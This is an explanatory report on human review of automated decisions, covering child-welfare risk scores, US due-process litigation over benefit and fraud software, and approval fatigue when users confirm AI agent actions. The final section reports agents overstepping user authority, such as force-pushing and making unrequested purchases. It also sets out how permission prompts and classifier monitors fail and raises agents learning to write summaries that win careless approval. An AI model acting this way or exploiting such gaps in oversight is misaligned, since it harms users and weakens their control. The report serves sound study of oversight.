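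A fault in the software then created a natural experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with the agency could appear to have none. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares workers' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. The data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

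The workers used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the rate for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. With the tool in place, they investigated 66% of all calls that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, which required a supervisor's approval each time.

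Caseworkers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, caseworkers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

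Workers showed little sign of correcting overstated scores outside the highest range. Review therefore gave less protection to families whose scores were too high than to children whose scores were too low. This is a serious limit on the result, because an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic.

The change in behavior after August 2016 shows that workers were not ignoring the tool. They may not have detected its errors, though, because someone who listened to the call, read the records and paid little attention to the score would also investigate more families whose real risk was high. This distinction matters only for explaining the workers' thinking, since a child whose danger the software missed benefits either way.

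A more damaging objection is that the study defines the right score as the one the same model would have given with correct data. It therefore tests whether workers can make up for missing data, and is much weaker evidence about whether they can correct a badly designed model. Correcting individual cases also left the fault in the software, much as Green would predict, although it prevented some of the harm. The researchers suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, which implies that they did not detect it.

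### Racial disparities at the hotline

The glitch study found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps, though Black children's investigation rate fell slightly and white children's rose slightly. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later examined what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that its decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with workers deciding and would have been 20 with the algorithm alone.

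*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeats the analysis with updated data from the county and reaches the same main conclusion. That conclusion still depends on a hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved. Workers could narrow it by sparing Black families pointless investigations, by investigating more white families without good reason, or by missing Black children in danger.

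Risk scores can also correct caseworkers' judgments. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. These workers already wanted greater equality, so staff less committed to that goal might use the score differently.

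Critics of the Allegheny tool object that its predictions draw on records of families' past contact with public agencies, which are longest for the families those agencies watch most closely. Better overrides would not fix this, because rejecting a score does not undo the years of unequal surveillance behind it. The county has since revised the model, and was still using the tool in early 2023, when the US Justice Department was reportedly examining whether it discriminated against people with disabilities.

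### What set the Allegheny workers apart

The hotline workers may have caught errors because they had independent information. They heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. Dutch officials apparently had less to go on. Independent information may be necessary for catching errors, but it was not enough in Poland, where clerks sat face to face with the person they were profiling and still almost never changed the profile.

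Experience and formal authority do not clearly distinguish the two cases either. The researchers stress that the Allegheny workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, but Polish clerks had also chosen whom to help before 2014. Both groups faced an obstacle to disagreeing with the algorithm, since Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval and Polish clerks had to give a detailed justification.

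The remaining differences are more promising explanations. Allegheny's workers had time to inspect the records. The county also treated risk as one consideration among several, so a worker could accept a high score and still decide against an investigation, for instance because there had been a recent one. Workers also handled calls with low scores, which gave them a chance to catch cases the algorithm had missed. In Poland, the ministry introduced profiling partly to reduce variation between clerks, so frequent overrides would have defeated one of its purposes.

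The county may have been a better-run agency. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county had an ethical analysis done before it deployed the tool and an independent evaluation done afterwards. The county also let outsiders study an embarrassing fault. An agency like this is more likely to support its reviewers and to produce the data that make them look good, whereas the Dutch system is famous because it failed.

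Three cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered. The override rates are not comparable, because Poland's covers every profile and Allegheny's 34% covers only calls with the most serious label. Only Allegheny has an estimate of how often workers caught errors, and it comes from a single technical fault. Comparisons within one agency would be more informative. For example, the glitch study raises the question of whether workers who joined the hotline after the tool arrived, and never learned to decide without a score, would catch as many wrong scores as those who joined before it.

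## US due process cases on automated benefit and fraud decisions

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts generally treat benefits as property once a person qualifies for them. American judges mostly ask whether the person affected had a fair chance to correct the software's errors, whereas researchers who study caseworkers ask whether officials corrected them. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a state from due process, though it might exempt an organization from Article 22 of the GDPR. But a state may satisfy due process with a clear letter and a right of appeal, even if its software is poor.

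### Notice, a hearing and a balance of costs

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must tell a welfare recipient their reasons and then offer her a hearing before they end her payments. At the hearing she can present evidence and question witnesses against her, and an impartial official must decide based on the evidence given there. The justices worried that a poor person who wrongly lost her payments would have nothing to live on while she appealed.

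Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Those benefits do not depend on financial need, and the decision rests largely on medical reports. The Court said that judges should decide how much process is due by weighing three factors:

- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the current procedure will take it from her wrongly, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk
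- the government's interests, including what the extra safeguard would cost

Suppose the rent agency refuses 200 claims worth $3,000 each, 50 of them wrongly. If officials phoned all 200 claimants first, at $50 a call, and this prevented 40 of the mistakes, the agency would spend $10,000 to prevent $120,000 in wrongful refusals. Judges do not usually calculate like this, and few agencies could give them the numbers. But the second factor makes the share of errors a reviewer catches legally relevant, because a check that catches almost none hardly reduces the risk.

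The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines notice and hearings. An agency cannot explain a refusal if its software keeps no record of the rules it applied. A hearing does little good if the hearing officer trusts the computer and the claimant cannot afford an expert to examine the code. Citron did not think keeping a person in the process would solve this, because automation bias can turn the computer's suggestion into the final decision. She also warned that programmers can change a policy by mistranslating it into code, without the public notice that a new rule normally requires.

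Citron wanted software to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on its output. She also argued that judges applying *Mathews* should count how finding a fault would benefit everyone the software affects, which could change the result considerably. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine the code isn't worthwhile for one $3,000 claim, but it is if the same fault affects 1,000 claims.

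### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho uses Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to pay for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor visits each person, completes a roughly six-page form about their needs, and enters the answers into software that calculates their budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation for a woman called K.C. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other needs.

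People worked at every stage of this process, but they had little power over the budget. A state employee reviewed each participant's spending plan but had to treat the budget as fixed. If the participant appealed the decision, a hearing officer could send the plan back to the employee but could not change the budget either.

Judge Lynn Winmill found good reason to doubt the budgets. The state had begun with 3,512 participants' records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and ended up building the tool from 733. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state argued that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample, but Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were others the state had not found. The state also had not recalculated the tool every year, though it knew it should, and had never checked how many people got too little.

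The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10–15% of participants, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. The state responded that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill was right to reject this defense, because one person's unspent budget does not pay for another person's care.

Idaho once had a real human check, because participants could ask officials to reconsider their budgets. Officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The tool's overall error rate could have been much lower, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask. The state's estimate of 15% would fit if about a quarter of participants had asked and officials had found every inadequate budget. Even so, the 62% figure was strong evidence that the tool needed repair, but Idaho abolished reconsideration instead. Two program managers still reviewed appeals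 informally, but they could raise a budget only if the participant's health and safety required it.

The participants sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, challenging the tool, the appeal process and the notices, which told people that their budgets had fallen but not why. Winmill stopped the cuts until the state sent notices he had approved and gave participants copies of the documents behind their budgets. On appeal, the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

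In 2016 Winmill ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial additional safeguards, as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. A settlement that year required the state to develop a new system with the participants' involvement. The litigation therefore addressed the tool itself, whose flaws a better letter or a more attentive hearing officer could not have fixed.

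### Arkansas and the nurses

Until 2016, Arkansas let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. It then gave the decision to an algorithm whose result nurses could not change. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explains that a nurse still met the person and asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours.

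Seven beneficiaries sued in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state while the case continued.

They won the next stage because of how the state had adopted the algorithm. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice of the new rule, and barred it from using the algorithm until it did. The ruling fits Citron's point about policy that enters through code, though it rested on state administrative law rather than *Goldberg*. The weakness of such a ruling is that a state can comply without changing the formula. Arkansas proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal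 ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The trial court held the department in contempt over the emergency rule, but the state supreme court reversed. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have evaded the order by "running to the legislature" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

The federal government refused to let Arkansas return the decision to nurses. The agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the Arkansas program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. One of its officials later wrote that it would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The official saw a defect in the same discretion that legislators treat as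 a safeguard when they require human review, presumably because two nurses could give the same patient different hours. Both views have some merit, but the official's left patients with no nurse who could correct the formula.

### Michigan's fraud software

From October 2013 until August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decide whether people had committed fraud. The fullest description is a dissenting judge's summary of what the trial court had learned, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

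MiDAS opened a case if a former employer objected to a claim, or if a worker's quarterly income did not seem to match her benefits. To check this, it averaged income as Robodebt did, but over the 13 weeks of a quarter. In the dissent's example, a woman who received benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March seemed to have earned $100 a week in January, so her benefits looked improper.

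MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. The first question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The second asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, which had these results:

| Answer | What MiDAS decided |
| --- | --- |
| I needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim | Fraud |
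| I had not been paid yet, reported net pay, did not understand how to report, or thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Nothing; the case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

If a claimant truthfully wrote on the questionnaire that she needed the money, MiDAS treated the answer as an admission of fraud. But most fraud findings were made against people who did not reply. Many probably never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS searched six years of past claims and used whatever address was on file. A later notice of the finding gave a phone number, but state auditors found that the agency left over 90% of the calls unanswered.

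The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value, plus interest of 1% a month. By the dissent's calculation, $400 of benefits could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. The agency could then collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. Its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used the system.

### How often the fraud findings were wrong

People often compare two figures from Michigan, where 93% of fraud findings were wrong when software acted alone and 44% were wrong when staff took part. The Associated Press (2017) reported both in May 2017, before the state had finished reviewing the cases. The 93% refers to 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 44% was doubtful at that stage, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment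 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published the same day as the AP report, gave a reversal rate of 47.5%, or 6,872 of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's final count, which is better and covers everyone who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

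| | Software decided alone | Software referred the case to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Staff involvement probably helped, but not nearly enough. In cases that had gone to an investigator, more than four in ten fraud findings were ones the agency could not defend.

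The table does not show how much the investigators helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Most automatic findings followed a failure to reply, whereas people who answered "other" left the automatic process and may have explained themselves. The table also omits everyone an investigator cleared, because those cases never became fraud findings.

The Michigan figures are consistent with investigators catching most of the wrong flags or none of them. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases, of which 85 were wrong, as in the automatic group. If they kept all 15 correct accusations and 44% of their findings were still wrong, they must have made about 12 wrong findings and cleared the other 73 people, catching 86% of the wrong flags. But if only 44 of the 100 flags were wrong, investigators could have approved every one and produced the same 44%.

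The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefits even after a reversal. But they did not deserve the fourfold penalty, and a questionnaire with eight possible answers was a poor way to establish their intent.

In Michigan's partial review of May 2017, which covered only cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals (about 4,950 cases) came from averaging wages over a quarter. As in Robodebt, an official who averaged the wages got the same wrong answer as the software. Finding the error required weekly pay records, which the agency said employers often would not provide. The Michigan cases therefore support the critics' claim that a reviewer can leave an algorithm's error in place, but in many of these cases the cause was the rule the reviewer had to apply, not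 a tendency to trust the machine.

### Human investigators as the remedy

The federal Department of Labor, which supervises state unemployment programs, told Michigan in September 2015 that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make the finding. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director of Michigan's unemployment agency, replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal manuals, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. She had already turned off the automatic findings the month before, after staff warned her that MiDAS was producing fraud accusations too often. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal law.

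From then on only trained staff decided fraud cases. This was a clear improvement on sending a questionnaire and treating a failure to reply as guilt. But in the year to September 2016, almost all of it after the change, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions that went through the appeals process. Not all of these cases were about fraud, and people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. Still, the agency plainly kept making many mistakes after trained staff took over.

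In another federal lawsuit over the fraud findings, the state argued that the case was moot because employees now reviewed and issued them all, Metro Times reported. The state was using human review to try to end judicial scrutiny of its software, much as Green would expect. Its argument was reasonable for future findings, but it did not address the harm to people whose wages the state had already taken.

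### Suing the officials and suing the state

Two groups of claimants challenged MiDAS in separate courts. In *Cahoo*, the federal case, one group sued officials and contractors personally. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit rejected this defense at an early stage, holding that the claimants had a clearly established right to a hearing before they lost their property, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

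In 2023 the same court granted immunity to the last two officials. The trial judge had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so the court considered only the facts of four people. None of the four had lost current benefits. The state had taken their money, or refused them new benefits, months or years after the fraud finding, and on paper they could have appealed in the meantime. *Goldberg* concerned payments that stopped before any hearing, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly covered the four people's situation.

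The dissenting judge thought the state had deprived the four claimants of property when it declared them guilty, so a right to appeal later could not make up for the missing hearing. She noted that none of them had received the letters or understood their importance. Patti Jo Cahoo discovered her debt of more than $34,000 on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. The majority accepted that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but nobody had linked the two officials to the delivery of the letters. The dissent better describes what claimants went through, though the majority's stronger point is that the two officials may not have been responsible for all of it.

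The majority also said that it would have decided the case the same way if staff had run every step of the process. On this view, a procedure can be fair without a human reviewer, and adding one does not fix an unfair procedure, so neither critics nor defenders of human review can draw much support from the Constitution.

The second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went better for the claimants. Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014 that he had misled the agency and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before considering his evidence. In September it reviewed the evidence, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money. Human review corrected the mistake, but only after the harm that the protest was supposed to prevent.

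Bauserman sued the agency itself under Michigan's constitution. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can recover money from the state if it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature can create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and allowed no damages in this case. In a separate opinion, the court held that governmental immunity is no defense to such claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. The state settled for $20 million three months after the main ruling, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. The settlement was in addition to more than $20.8 million that the agency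 had said it was refunding after its own review.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Tennessee checks Medicaid eligibility with an automated system operated by the consulting firm Deloitte. A person who stops qualifying on one ground may still qualify on another, such as a disability. Thirty-five adults and children sued in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, alleging that the state had wrongly ended people's coverage.

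A federal judge ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2024 after a five-day trial. According to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024), written by some of the plaintiffs' lawyers, the state violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The judge found fault with the notices that ended coverage, the state's policies on hearings, and its failure to screen people accurately for coverage based on disability.

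The screening failure would be hard for a reviewer to catch. If the software never checks whether a woman qualifies because of her disability, an official who reviews the reasons given for ending her coverage may find all of them correct. To catch the error, the official would have to look for what the software had left out. The claimants asked the court to forbid the state to end anyone's coverage before it had considered every ground on which the person might qualify (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024). They also asked for individual notices, a meaningful chance to appeal, and, for people who had already lost coverage, its restoration until the state had properly decided their eligibility.

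Tennessee's claimants kept their class action, so the judge could examine how the system worked for everyone. In *Cahoo*, the class action failed, so a dispute about tens of thousands of fraud findings narrowed to questions about four people's mail and email.

### Delay, cost and a new Michigan settlement

The lawsuits took so long that the right decision often came years after the harm. Bauserman lost his tax refund in 2015, and the court approved his settlement in 2024. Part of the delay was a dispute over whether he had sued soon enough. A Michigan appeals court ruled in 2017 that he had not, and the state supreme court ruled in 2019 that he had. Idaho had still not introduced the new system it promised in 2016, so in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

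Few claimants could pay for such a case themselves. Federal civil rights law makes these cases possible by letting winning claimants recover their lawyers' fees, but the lawyers have to work for years without knowing whether they will win. Winmill ordered Idaho to pay $400,234 for the first four years of the participants' legal work, not counting the motions he was then deciding. The state had wanted to postpone $173,547 of that, including the cost of investigating the budget tool, but Winmill replied that understanding the tool had been crucial to the participants' success.

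Michigan's agency was soon sued again for collecting money too early. In *Saunders*, a class action filed in January 2022, workers alleged that it had demanded repayment of pandemic benefits before deciding whether they had protested or appealed on time. Bauserman had lost his tax refund in much the same way after MiDAS accused him, although *Saunders* was not about an algorithm's findings. In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) that it will no longer collect a debt until the claimant has exhausted her appeals and had a chance to request a waiver.

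A claimant keeps her money while she disputes the debt, so this remedy protects her even when nobody catches the error quickly, provided she knows she can protest. The agency has promised letters in plain language, coaching sessions and a new computer system that will "automate the protests and appeals process". Automation should help claimants if it speeds up filing and sorting. But if it means fewer officials read the protests, people like Bauserman could wait just as long for someone to look at their evidence.

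## Approval fatigue when people confirm the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before a step that could do damage, an agent often shows a permission prompt that describes the step and asks the user to allow or deny it. This human review happens at a much faster pace than review in a benefits office, and the requirement usually comes from a software company rather than a law. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined in April 2026.

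The user has some advantages over the rent official. The user knows what he asked for, and a mistake usually hurts him or his employer instead of a stranger. But the official might decide 60 cases in a day, while a coding agent can ask for dozens of approvals during a single task.

### How approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must confirm many actions, most of them harmless. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a login page. The agent asks permission to run a test, edit a file, install a package and run the test again, and he is right to approve each request. After forty such requests, he may approve the forty-first out of habit, even if it would delete a database that his colleagues use.

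Permission prompts interrupt users' work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests in a follow-up survey, just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures are probably worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

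Even attentive users can't judge a command if the prompt doesn't show what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents destroying, altering or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people don't post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

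In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of agent action without a close look. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the association held after adjustment for how much they used agents.

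All of that evidence is self-reported, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined behavior in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked agent-written code for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. They had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved.

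### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces the permission prompt. The classifier is a model that sorts the agent's actions into acceptable and dangerous ones.

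To justify the change, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

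The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

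Using both the classifier and the testers would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They might have done better if the classifier had first removed most of the harmless prompts, or worse if they had known about it, but the study tested neither arrangement.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue predicts such a drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the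 failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

One possible explanation is that the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own projects. A programmer who sees a command that would erase his own database may react differently. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The company was defending its own product change, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. It reports catch rates for the testers and the classifier, but not how often either blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

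Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but a model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

The study strongly supports the critics' premise that people do not reliably catch errors, at least when they click through routine prompts. But Anthropic concludes that more software should replace the reviewer, which Green rejects. The classifier easily outperformed inattentive users, but that is a low standard, and it still let through one dangerous command in nine.

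### Why 97% approval proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because careful reviewers also approve most prompts when few are dangerous. Suppose ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves 99%. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random approves 97% but stops, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous ones. The worse reviewer has the lower approval rate because the rate doesn't measure whether the right prompts were rejected. Override rates could not identify token review in the two rent agencies for the same reason.

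The same users reject 39% of the plans that agents present before starting work, so they are willing to say no when they have something they can judge. This does not show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans. A programmer may reject a plan because he prefers another approach, and an agent probably gets a whole plan wrong more often than it proposes a harmful command.

### The classifier's own mistakes

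Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, reports a less favorable result for the classifier. The company collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

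In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier work.

Wang and colleagues would expect this kind of mistake. They argue that a model cannot replace the user's judgment because requests are often vague and only the user has the missing information. They also cite industry practice, since none of their 21 systems relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. That evidence is now dated, because a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Their reasoning about consent is still sound, but asking users only helps if they think about the question.

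Such classifiers have had some outside testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested auto mode on deliberately difficult cases. Anthropic says the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. A separate benchmark, AmPermBench, found that when instructions were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

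The engineering post calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% catch rate, because the experiment measured people clicking through a stream of prompts, not an engineer carefully examining one change to a payment system.

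### Independent experiments with users

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks participants had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

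One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and asked people to approve the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 without missing any excessive actions, but fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. People using it approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The group with its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks actions it considers dangerous instead of asking about them.

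Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with that group.

People who saw every prompt still stopped about 60% of the excessive actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had no other work to do and only 18 requests to consider, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were excessive. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these conditions mattered most, but prompts seem to work better when they are few and readable.

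Better information helps as well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices. Volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt.

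| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

In this report's terms, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and the wrongful override rate from 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval includes zero, so this further gain could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had more reason to stay alert than most users do.

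The better prompts also take 33 seconds each, about twice as long as the basic one. Fifty of them would take almost half an hour, and a user who finds the basic prompt's 16 seconds annoying may not read them. They are practical only for the few actions important enough to justify the time.

### An impossible job for the user

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that agent developers have given users a job they can't do well. They point out that users have to do their own work while judging each step the agent takes, foreseeing its effects and keeping track of the plan. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than users can read them. Companies tell users to double-check the output but give them little help in doing so.

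They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which applies Bainbridge's point about declining skills to people who use agents. They add a risk specific to systems trained on human feedback. If a company counts approvals as successes, the agent may learn from tired users' clicks to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next approval even more careless.

The first part of the argument has good support. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The claim about declining skill is less certain for agents, because much of the evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the training problem only as a possibility.

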